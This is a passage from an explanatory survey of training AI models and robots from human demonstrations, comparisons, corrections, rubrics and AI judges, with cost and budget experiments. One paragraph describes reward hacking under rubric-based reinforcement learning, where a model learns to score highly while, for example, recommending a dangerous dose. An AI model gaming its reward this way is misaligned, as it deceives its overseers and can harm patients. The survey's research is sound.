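The method also worked on a real robot arm with a human teacher. The arm had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. From the ten hardest starting positions, the method succeeded eight times, while diffusion policy succeeded three times with the same data.

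### Why demonstrations usually come first

Most systems that use both types of feedback begin with demonstrations and then add comparisons. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan and colleagues (2019) argue for starting with demonstrations because comparisons alone are very inefficient, and for adding comparisons because good robot demonstrations are hard to get.

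The method first uses the demonstrations to estimate the reward roughly, which rules out many possibilities before the first comparison. It then uses them to generate better questions, so that people compare sensible paths. In simulations, it needed significantly fewer comparisons than a method without demonstrations.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) develops the same approach. Demonstrations set the initial belief, and the robot then chooses comparisons to find the exact reward, taking into account how well the person can answer them. The method also determines when the robot should use each type of feedback. For example, a demonstrated path around a laptop shows that the arm should keep its distance, and a comparison can show how much speed it should give up to do so. Merker and colleagues also used comparisons to ask about qualities that the demonstrations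 had not covered.

Corrections can fill the second role too, as the human takeovers in *PACER* and π\*₀.₆ did. When Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues taught an arm to pour marbles from a bottle into a bowl, the teacher took over completely in the early attempts and, from the sixteenth on, gave only directions for small adjustments. The success rate rose from 60 per cent at attempt 26 to 90 per cent by attempt 41.

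### Where the order fails

A poor demonstrator can make the learner perform worse. In Enduro, the expert played so badly that every agent surpassed human play, and adding demonstrations made the agents worse. In Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues automatically labelled each demonstration clip as better than the agent's own, which lowered the agent's score. The expert had never used the best tactic, which is to tunnel through the side of the wall and let the ball bounce behind it.

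Adding comparisons can also undo a good start from imitation. In Private Eye, imitation alone was hard to beat, and adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the automatic labels kept the demonstrations in use.

Later training may also erase what the demonstrations taught. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, raise this objection to training in two stages. Their method, LEOPARD, trains one reward model on everything at once. It treats each demonstration as better than anything the agent has done, and each failed demonstration as worse. For any behaviour τ that outranks others, the reward model R should make τ a likely choice from the set containing τ and everything below it:

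$$P = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau' < \tau} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}.$$

As before, β measures how reliably people choose. With only one behaviour below τ, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers compared LEOPARD with a two-stage method that first infers a reward from demonstrations and then adjusts it with comparisons. Simulated teachers gave the feedback. The table shows average final scores, with the older methods at their best setting for each task.

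| Feedback and method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, LEOPARD | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Demonstrations only, LEOPARD | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Half of each, LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Demonstrations only, older method | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| Half of each, in two stages | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

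The two-stage method did worse in all four tasks than the older method did with demonstrations alone. Replacing half of the demonstrations with comparisons therefore hurt performance when training happened in stages, but not consistently when LEOPARD used both together. Some of the gaps between LEOPARD's own scores, such as those in Half Cheetah, are small enough to be due to chance. The two-stage results may also reflect this particular implementation, since Ibarz and colleagues had good results when they began with demonstrations. But their agents kept learning from the demonstrations until the end of training, which suggests that the problem is dropping the demonstrations rather than starting with them.

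Under LEOPARD's rule, the reward model learns that the teacher's behaviour is better than the agent's, even if the agent surpasses the teacher. Using failed demonstrations alongside successful ones raised LEOPARD's score in Cliff Walking from 580 to 883 but lowered it in Ant from 3,000 to 754.

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues could not give a first demonstration of how to catch a swinging or moving ball with their equipment, because the task was too fast. The teacher instead gave occasional directions for either the arm or the gripper. By the end of training, the robot always caught the ball within two attempts, and on the first attempt 40 per cent of the time.

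Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, trained a simulated car in advance for many possible passengers, who differed in their preferred lane, speed and following distance. While driving, the car could ask its passenger to choose between two actions from a set of five, such as speeding up or moving left. It asked only if the answer was likely to improve its next decision by more than a set amount. For example, if the passenger is equally likely to want either of two lanes, and the right one scores 10 points and the wrong one scores 0, a reliable answer raises the expected score from 5 to 10. The answer wouldn't raise the expected score if both lanes scored the same. The car scored higher than two alternatives while asking fewer questions, and people in a user study preferred both its questions and its driving.

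In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) let a person give a robot all three kinds of feedback in any order. Someone teaching a robot to attach a chair leg may guide the whole motion, then fix the angle of the leg, then rank a few attempts, and return to any of these at any time. The reward model learns to score whatever the person provided above slightly altered versions of it. The robot then calculates its best path directly, without reinforcement learning, so it does not have to learn by trial and error while someone is holding its arm. In the user study, this robot learned motions closer to what participants wanted than robots using earlier methods of combining feedback did, and participants preferred it.

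## Training experiments with language models

Researchers can fix the total number of examples used to train a language model and vary the split between written answers and comparisons. In most results, training works best with a small share of written answers first and comparisons afterwards. Written answers alone work better when the total is small, and a few of them can work better than hundreds of comparisons when the model has to imitate one person's style.

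### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested such splits in more than 1,000 training runs. Each run started from a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained to respond to requests. The budget ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. They used 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of it for written answers for SFT and the rest for comparisons for DPO. DPO always came second. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and they repeated the experiment on models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

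The experiments used a separately trained model for each of four tasks. For two of them, summarising Reddit posts and replying to users, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the models' outputs with reference texts. For the other two, automatic checks measured how well the models followed precise instructions and how many grade-school maths problems they solved.

Below about 1,000 examples, written answers alone gave the best results. With larger datasets, the best mixes contained more comparisons, often three for every written answer. In summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples of which a quarter were written answers did about as well as 20,000 of which three-quarters were. The pattern was similar with KTO, a method that learns from answers marked as good or bad.

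A likely reason is that the extra information in a written answer matters most when the model hasn't yet learned what an answer should look like. Once it has, further written answers mostly repeat what it can already do, while comparisons can show which of several plausible answers is better.

The experiment measures how much a model learns from each type of example, not how hard the examples are for people to produce. GPT-4o wrote the maths solutions. For helpfulness, the "written answers" were the responses already rated highest in an existing dataset.

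### The cold start

Training on comparisons alone often failed. When Raghavendra and colleagues used DPO without SFT, smaller base models hardly improved on any task. Larger ones eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in maths. The researchers call this the *cold-start problem*.

A problem with DPO arises when good answers look very different from what the base model writes. The base model often answered maths questions with a bare number, even when prompted to work step by step. DPO penalises departures from the reference model, which here was the base model, so the penalty discouraged the step-by-step style favoured in the comparisons. Weakening the penalty helped slightly.

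DPO can also lower its training loss without changing what the model writes, because the loss depends on how many times more likely an answer has become, not on how likely it is. Raising a good answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in 100 billion lowers the loss as much as raising it from 1 to 10 per cent, but in the first case the model will still almost never write the answer.

One test question asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs \$5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs \$33 and the other costs twice as much, so the correct answer is \$104. The table shows how four versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered this question, and the average length of each version's answers to 50 questions.

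| Training | Answer about the boots | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$200, with no working | 289 characters |
| 10,000 comparisons | None, because it kept repeating one line | 568 characters |
| 1,000 written answers | \$94, after subtracting the \$5 | 426 characters |
| 1,000 written answers, then 9,000 comparisons | \$104 | 446 characters |

The solutions in the training data averaged 457 characters. When trained on comparisons alone, the model learned to write more, but not to reason in the required format. Moving a tenth of the budget or less to written answers improved maths performance by 15 to 20 per cent. Instruction following improved more gradually, where the base model's style was already closer to what the task required.

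Raghavendra and colleagues generated the candidate answers for the maths comparisons with a model already trained on 1,000 written answers, rather than the base model, and GPT-4o scored them. Even the runs without SFT therefore depended indirectly on written answers. A team with no written answers would have to compare the base model's own drafts, most of which would be poor, though they would at least be answers that the model might write. Raghavendra and colleagues also note that some recent reasoning models improved without SFT, so the cold start is not inevitable in all reinforcement learning.

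### What a split costs

For the maths task, GPT-4o cost \$0.0023 per written answer and \$0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier estimates of \$0.50 to \$1.00 per written answer and \$0.67 per comparison. They give the ratio as between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, but these figures imply a range from 0.75 to 1 up to 1.5 to 1, so a human comparison is not reliably cheaper than a written answer.

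Suppose a team has \$10,000, and pays \$1.00 per written answer and \$0.67 per comparison:

| Share of money for written answers | Written answers | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 25% | 2,500 | about 11,200 |
| 10% | 1,000 | about 13,400 |

At this size, the experiments favour the splits with 10 or 25 per cent. With only \$500, the team should probably buy 500 written answers and no comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated cost ratios from 10 to 1 down to 1 to 5. Spending most of the money on written answers was worthwhile only when the budget was small or the answers were much cheaper than comparisons.

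These prices would not apply to the hospital, which has to pay doctors. If a doctor needs four minutes to write a reply and three to compare two drafts, the cost ratio of writing to comparing is 4 to 3.

Even for crowd workers, the price of a comparison is uncertain. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put it at about \$1.30. At that price, \$9,000 buys only about 6,900 comparisons. They used each comparison twice, first training the model on the preferred answer with SFT and then on the pair with DPO. This avoids paying separately for written answers, but the model can only copy answers that someone has already produced.

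In one test by Banerjee and colleagues, training on a small set of human comparisons made Qwen2.5 7B's summaries worse. Before training, an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 41 per cent of the time. After training on 230 comparisons, the rate was 20 per cent, and the model needed about 6,000 comparisons to recover. They suggest that a small dataset can damage an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it. The training included supervised fine-tuning on the preferred summaries, so the comparisons themselves may not have caused the damage.

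Raghavendra and colleagues' recommendations have several limits. They tested only offline methods, which use a fixed set of comparisons and no separate reward model. Some of their data was synthetic, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In maths, even the best mix of written answers and comparisons was only modestly better than written answers alone.

### Larger models and reasoning tasks

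Experiments suggest that the exact split of the annotation budget matters less than whether the model gets any written answers at all. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated the four tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They also tried GRPO, an online method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, automatic checks or reward models score them, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

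Wang and colleagues looked for splits between written answers and comparisons that performed nearly as well as the best one. On most tasks, splits covering 55 to 75 per cent of the possible range achieved at least 90 per cent of the best performance. The range of near-best splits generally widened as models grew and as written answers became more expensive relative to comparisons. In the cost tests, the researchers left out training on comparisons alone because it consistently did worse than the other splits.

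A tolerance of 10 per cent is generous. If the best split solves 80 per cent of maths problems, one that solves 72 per cent still counts as close. Larger models also score higher, so the same percentage allows a larger absolute drop. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain much of the widening. Their results are compatible with the large savings in data that Raghavendra and colleagues found. Once performance has levelled off, four times as much data may add only a few per cent, so a slightly better split can improve performance as much as thousands of extra examples.

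Wang and colleagues recommend testing five splits on a small model and using the middle of the range that works well. In their data, this gave a larger model at least 95 per cent of its best performance in 94 per cent of cases. They tested budgets of up to 15,000 examples and always used the same kind of task for training and testing.

Model size can also change which type of feedback works better. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on grade-school maths, using either reference solutions or pairs of the model's own answers. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

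| Parameters | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 |

SFT outperformed DPO at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion SFT added only 0.6 points, while DPO added 8.0. The largest model could already solve three-quarters of the problems, so it probably had little to learn from copying reference solutions. Training on pairs of its own answers could still help it avoid the patterns that led to errors.

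Li started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment does not show that a large base model can do without written answers. Formatting also distorts the scores. Before the experiment's training, the 3-billion-parameter model found the right answer 62.9 per cent of the time but presented it in the required form only 10.7 per cent of the time. More lenient marking would have added 3.9 points to the SFT score at 7 billion parameters.

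The differences between methods almost disappeared on harder problems. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters, five methods, including SFT and DPO, were up to 19.3 points apart on grade-school maths but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a set of competition problems. A result from one reasoning task may therefore not apply to another.

### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Budget experiments usually aim for answers that most people would like. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, wanted a model to write like one particular person, who might be willing to provide only a handful of texts. Their method, DITTO, generates comparisons from those texts:

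1. The model trains briefly on the person's texts by SFT.
2. It writes several new texts for the same prompts.
3. DPO trains it to prefer the person's texts to its own, and its later texts to its earlier ones.
4. The process returns to step 2 with the updated model.

With four demonstrations and ten new texts for each, one round produces 40 comparisons that nobody has to judge. Training on these comparisons also teaches the model what to avoid, which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not do directly.

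In a user study, 16 people each provided four emails, usually by editing a draft from GPT-4. They chose between emails from different systems without knowing which system wrote each one. DITTO won 68.8 per cent of its comparisons, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) won 55.5 per cent. GPT-4 won 51.6 per cent when its prompt included the person's emails, and 46.9 per cent when people wrote their own prompts.

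Shaikh and colleagues then tested whether comparisons could replace the demonstrations. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of texts generated by Mistral 7B, the model they were adapting. Training with DITTO on the four demonstrations brought the model close to the demonstrated style, but training with DPO on all 500 comparisons did not. Comparisons helped more when the pairs came from a model already trained on the demonstrations, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 of them.

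This happened because neither text in a pair resembled what the person wanted. If someone writes short, blunt emails and both drafts open with "I hope this message finds you well," choosing the less flowery draft does not show the model how to be blunt. This is similar to the cold start, except that Mistral 7B could already follow instructions and lacked only the person's style.

The result may not generalise, because it comes from one person who also helped to design the method. Nobody reported how long each kind of feedback took, but 500 comparisons at 20 seconds each would take nearly three hours, probably much longer than editing four emails. In this test, writing was a better use of the person's effort than judging the unadapted model's drafts, but that does not mean training on comparisons is ineffective, since DITTO itself relies on them.

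Adapting a model so closely to one person can make it lose other skills. Some DITTO models replied to programming requests by saying that they had no idea how to write code. The researchers solved this by switching off the added training for unrelated requests.

Participants mostly edited drafts, so their feedback was close to correction. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) gives two options for using such edits, SFT and DPO. With either one, the model is trained on at least one text close to what the person wants, which is not guaranteed when both texts are model drafts.

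### Why a separate reward model can help

Training a reward model on people's comparisons and then using it to train the language model usually works better than training the language model on the comparisons directly, as in DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, investigate why this happens even though the reward model learns only from the same comparisons and so cannot add any information about people's preferences.

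They first prove that under ideal conditions the two methods produce the same model. In the simplest version, there is no reference policy. Direct training chooses the policy π̂ that maximises

$$\sum \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

Reward-model training maximises the same expression with r(x, y) in place of log π(y | x). If the reward model can represent exactly the functions that log π can, the best reward is log π̂. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that earns a high reward while keeping its answers varied, as measured by the entropy H:

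$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)\big] + H(\pi) = \max_\pi\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is again π̂. The proof assumes that both stages find the exact optimum. With a reference policy, it also assumes that the model can represent the best possible policies.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to recreate these conditions. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts, and used the same comparisons, starting point and DPO procedure for both methods. In the two-stage version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o rated the two-stage models' summaries as better. When both methods started from the same SFT model, the two-stage win rate was 10 to 12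 points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the number of human comparisons.

The researchers tested several possible reasons:

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two-stage method trains for longer | Gave both methods the same number of training steps | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripled the training data by adding new posts | Almost no improvement |
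| Reward models make better use of varied data | Took all the compared summaries from a single model | The two-stage method still improved a model that had already trained by DPO |

In experiments, reward models predicted unseen preferences more accurately than DPO-trained models used as judges, although both had the same starting point and data.

Their explanation is that a good judge can be simpler to learn than a good writer. Unlike Leike's argument, which is about what people find easy, this one is about what a neural network can learn from limited data. A judge of summaries might only need to check whether the main points are there, whereas a writer has to choose every word. Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so the two-stage method can learn a simple judge from the human data and then use computation to find a policy that the judge rates highly. Direct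 training has to search among all policies, including many that no simple judge would favour.

Three tests support this explanation:

- Reward models much smaller than the language model were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the same size. Larger ones were no better. Judging summaries therefore seems to require less capacity than writing them.
- When the task was to write two-word summaries, which makes writing much simpler, the two-stage method improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.
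- The researchers also scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which essentially counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the right order. A perfect judge would need to know the reference, and any writer who knew it could simply copy it. Judging is then no simpler than writing, and the two-stage method brought no improvement.

Swamy and colleagues predicted the last two results in advance, which makes the results more persuasive. But both changes could also reduce the gap for other reasons. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement, and a reward model that cannot predict the reference gives poor guidance under ROUGE-L. Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to disprove their explanation.

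### Evidence from harder tasks

A later paper, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), challenges part of this account. It proves that even if judging is simpler than writing, it does not follow that DPO-trained models are worse judges because they must also learn to write. A DPO-trained model's score for an answer depends on how much the answer's probability has risen during training, so the model can rank answers correctly while remaining very unlikely to write the good ones.

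One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. They are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A DPO-trained model with 1 billion parameters never produced a correct route itself, but it picked the correct route in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, slightly more than a separate reward model (98.0 per cent).

Razin and colleagues argue that DPO-trained models are often worse judges than separate reward models because they rely more on particular words. The reward models judged more accurately when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but not when the subject changed to maths or code. This undermines one explanation for the difference in accuracy that Swamy and colleagues measured, but not the broader idea that writing is harder to learn than judging. The route experiment is an extreme example of that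 difference, because the model learned to judge from comparisons without learning to write.

A small judge may also be inadequate for mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports an attempt to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to judge its own answers. Its judgement hardly improved, and using it as the reward model did not improve the answers. The same training made a 32-billion-parameter judge about 10 per cent more accurate. Swamy and colleagues' small judges were good enough for summarisation, though. The difference in difficulty between judging and writing therefore seems to help only if the judge can follow the work.

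The advantage of online training appears to shrink in larger models. *Aletheia* (2026) trained language models to check computer programs, and compared DPO on a fixed dataset with online GRPO. On a test of choosing the best of several candidates, GRPO scored 23.3 points higher at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.7 points higher at 14 billion. Some of this lead may come from extra information, because GRPO can collect new automatic scores as it trains. Swamy and colleagues' two-stage models learned only from the original comparisons.

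## Cost and scale in deployed systems

The best data mixes in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments often had three comparisons for every written answer. Developers of early chat models collected an even larger share of comparisons. Since then, developers have replaced many human comparisons with AI judges, automatic checks and written grading criteria. Comparing saves less time when the work is long, because reviewing one professional document can take an expert almost two hours.

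### InstructGPT and Llama 2

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank four to nine answers at a time to collect comparisons faster, since someone who has read nine answers can order them without rereading each pair. Labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time.

Written answers and rankings both improved the model in OpenAI's evaluations. People preferred the model trained on written answers over GPT-3 with a carefully designed prompt, and preferred the model that had also learned from rankings over both. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on both kinds of data over the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, the evaluations did not include a model trained on extra written answers that cost as much as the rankings, so they do not show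 that the rankings were a better use of the money.

A year later, Meta collected about 51 comparisons for every written answer, as it reported in *Llama 2* (2023).

| Model | Written answers | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 13,000 | 198,000 to 1.2 million pairs, from 33,000 rankings |
| Llama 2 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 |

Many of Meta's researchers initially preferred written answers to comparisons because each written answer carries more information. They started with public datasets, and the model improved notably when they replaced millions of those examples with a few thousand better ones written for them. But when they compared 180 human-written answers with the model's, they found that the model's were often as good. They then stopped buying written answers and put more effort into comparisons.

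The researchers gave several other reasons for the change. Comparisons were cheaper and faster to use. Annotators varied a lot in how well they wrote, and a model trained on their answers learned to imitate the bad ones too. The researchers thought people would differ less when comparing answers, so a reward model could learn to give the worst ones low scores. They also argued that imitation limits a model to the ability of the best annotators, while people can judge writing better than their own.

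The 180 examples are good evidence that more answers from the same writers would have added little. The other reasons are less certain, because Meta did not test what the same money would have achieved with better writers or stricter filtering. The change also worked partly because the model had already learned from written answers. In safety training, the researchers switched entirely to comparisons after a few thousand written examples, when the model's safe replies were often more detailed than those the average annotator wrote.

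Meta probably spent more labour overall on comparisons than on written answers, even if each comparison took less. The two responses in a comparison together averaged about 470 tokens, or roughly 350 words. Reading 1.4 million such pairs at 240 words a minute would take about 35,000 hours. Writing 27,540 answers would take less than 14,000 hours, even at half an hour each.

#### Why old comparisons lose value

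Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches. Each new version of the model produced different kinds of answers, and a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta therefore gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of training. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent had failed because its reward model was not updated in this way.

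Annotators also marked how much better the winning answer was, on a scale with four levels. Meta used this to add a margin m to the usual loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

The margin is larger for stronger preferences, so training pushes the scores of clearly different answers further apart. The table shows how often Meta's two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, gave a higher score to the answer that annotators had preferred.

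| Annotator's judgement of the winner | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The reward models did little better than chance on the closest pairs, even after training on more than a million comparisons. Some of this error probably comes from disagreement between annotators, which no reward model could predict. Close pairs may become more common as a model improves, because both of its answers are more likely to be good.

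### Comparisons labelled by AI

A language model can compare two answers in place of a person. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic used in 2022, a model compared answers for harmlessness using written principles, while people still compared answers for helpfulness.

AI labels are very cheap, but they can be less accurate than those from a reward model trained for the job. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent for each GPT-4o comparison. In Meta's test on pairs of answers, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 58.6 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 58.1 per cent on safety, compared with 63.2 and 64.5 per cent for Meta's own reward models. GPT-4 had not been trained on Meta's guidelines or its annotators' choices, so part of the gap may come from different standards.

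### Automatic checks of correctness

For problems with a known answer, a program can check the model's work without a reward model or human comparisons. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 computer-checkable prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. According to the paper, this approach reduces the complexity and cost of training on preferences.

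If a model answers each of 92,000 prompts 16 times, the checker labels about 1.5 million answers, slightly more than the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. Nobody has to read the answers, however long they are. People still have to write the problems and the reference answers or tests, and no such test exists for the reply to the dizzy patient.

For tasks without a simple check, developers have also reduced their use of human comparisons. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek says it dropped the usual reward model because that requires extensive human labelling. Instead, the language model scores answers itself using written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek reports better performance with only a small, varied set of human annotations. The larger version's 1.6 trillion parameters probably help, since the much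 smaller model in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* gained little from judging its own answers.

Developers still use human writing in training. *GLM-5* (2026) combined automatic rules, reward models and AI judges, and also used answers by human experts as examples of style and quality. These answers were meant to make the model sound more natural than it would if it learned only from model-generated text. This fits Shaikh and colleagues' results on personal style.

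### Grading criteria

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for answers to a particular prompt. For the dizzy patient, a doctor might require the reply to recommend a blood-pressure check, warn her not to stop the tablets without advice, and ask whether she has fainted. An AI judge then decides which criteria each draft meets. In a simple version, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

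where c_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not, and w_k is the weight of that criterion.

Rubrics replace human comparisons, but writing one is closer to stating what an answer should contain than to comparing two drafts, because a doctor can ask for something that neither draft includes. The doctor writes the criteria once, and the judge can apply them to any number of drafts.

*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small example with 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-selected criteria. The researchers trained a model on 80 per cent of the prompts and tested it on the other 81. The number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Answers also became a third shorter, so the model had not simply learned to write more. However, the researchers reported the best of ten versions on those same 81 prompts, which probably overstates the gain. Scores on the training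 prompts also fell later in training.

The AI judge cost about \$12, not counting the experts' work of writing the criteria. The 402 prompts had about 3,000 criteria in total. If each took an expert five minutes to write, at \$50 an hour, they would cost about \$12,500, roughly a thousand times as much as the judging.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports substantial gains from modest amounts of expert-written criteria. It links to a leaderboard run by Surge AI, which sells training data, so independent tests would be more convincing. By contrast, *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model write the criteria, and cites medical questions as a case where writing them by hand is prohibitively expensive.

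#### Criteria written by models

Developers can reduce the cost by deriving criteria from other human feedback. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an AI turns a reference answer, such as a doctor's demonstration, into a marking scheme that lists essential, important and optional points, along with common mistakes. The learner can then earn a high score with a very different reply, as long as it covers the same points.

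Lv and colleagues instead used their experts' comparisons to train a model that writes criteria for new questions. A research agent trained with these criteria did better than agents trained with general criteria defined by people or with criteria written by GPT-5. The roughly 5,000 comparisons could therefore help judge reports on questions the experts had never seen. *Rubricon* (2026) also trained a model on machine-written criteria but used expert-written ones for the final test, so a flaw in the training criteria was less likely to inflate the result.

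*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a bad answer can get a high rubric score. The judge may wrongly decide that the answer meets a criterion, or the criteria may leave out something important. For example, a reply could meet all three of the doctor's criteria and still recommend a dangerous dose. Both problems can get worse during training, as the model learns what earns a high score.

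### Demonstrations of long tasks by other models

An agent that searches the web and writes a report may take many steps, and a human demonstration has to include all of them. The developers of *QUEST* (2026), a research agent, replaced human demonstrators with another AI agent:

1. A teacher model attempts a research task using the same tools as the learner.
2. For open-ended tasks, GPT-5.2 polishes the final report.
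3. An automatic evaluation scores the result. The attempt joins the training data if it scores at least 1 on a task with an objective answer, or 0.475 on an open-ended task.
4. The learner imitates the remaining attempts by supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning.

Filtering removes many failures, but the much lower threshold for open-ended tasks lets imperfect reports through.

DeepSeek used teacher models in a different way. It trained more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined their skills in one model. The combined model writes an answer, and the relevant specialist gives its own probabilities for every possible next token at each point. Training minimises

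$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where π_Eᵢ is the policy of specialist i and wᵢ is its weight. This is called *on-policy distillation*, and it replaced a stage of reinforcement learning that had covered several kinds of task at once.

The method resembles DAgger with a model as the expert. The labels are cheap only after the specialist models exist, and DeepSeek trained those with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

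### What an expert's time buys

Long professional tasks show how much time people save by judging work instead of producing it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from 44 occupations do both. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, and their tasks came from their own work, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. Other experts in the same occupation then compared human and AI work without knowing which was which. OpenAI built the test to evaluate models, but the times also indicate what expert feedback would cost in training. These are the averages for 220 tasks:

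| | Producing the work | Reviewing a model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 404 minutes | 109 minutes |
| Cost | \$361 | \$86 |
| Source of the times | Experts' own reports | Logged by software |

Producing the work took 3.7 times as long as reviewing it and cost 4.2 times as much. Another table in the paper gives an average production time of 9.5 hours, which would raise the time ratio to 5.2. Either way, the saving is far smaller than in Leike's example of peer review. The review times come from each expert's first review of a task, and later reviews may be faster because the expert already knows the request and its files.

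The dollar figures use US median wages, roughly \$50 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues say this probably understates the cost of such experienced people. Raghavendra and colleagues note that developers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay for human annotation. Higher pay would increase both costs but not change their ratio if the same people did both jobs.

#### Paying for several reviews

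A single review is also not very reliable. Human graders agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader trained to imitate them agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. If one piece of work is always better and graders make errors independently, 71 per cent agreement implies that each grader is right about 82 per cent of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92 per cent of the time, but three reviews cost \$258, over two-thirds of the cost of producing the work. Producing the work gives the learner a complete example instead of one choice.

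Reviewing can also be a way to obtain demonstrations. Suppose an expert reviews a model's attempts at a task until one is better than a professional's work. If each attempt costs M to generate and R to review, and succeeds with probability w, the expected cost of an approved example is

$$\frac{M + R}{w}.$$

The table applies the formula to OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. A professional's own version costs \$361. Each GPT-5 attempt costs only about 76 cents, so reviewing accounts for nearly all the cost of using the model.

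| Model | Attempts judged better than the professional's | Cost of an approved example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | about \$690 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | about \$300 |
| o3 | 35.2% | about \$250 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | about \$220 |

Reviewing becomes cheaper than producing once about 24 per cent of the model's attempts succeed. If 80 per cent succeeded, an approved example would cost about \$110. This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to succeed on every task, but it may fail some tasks every time. Reviewers would also approve some bad work, which could be harmful. When other experts assessed the GPT-5 attempts that had lost, they rated about 29 per cent as bad or catastrophic, though they thought the model's version was better in 23 per cent of cases.

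### Remote-controlled robots

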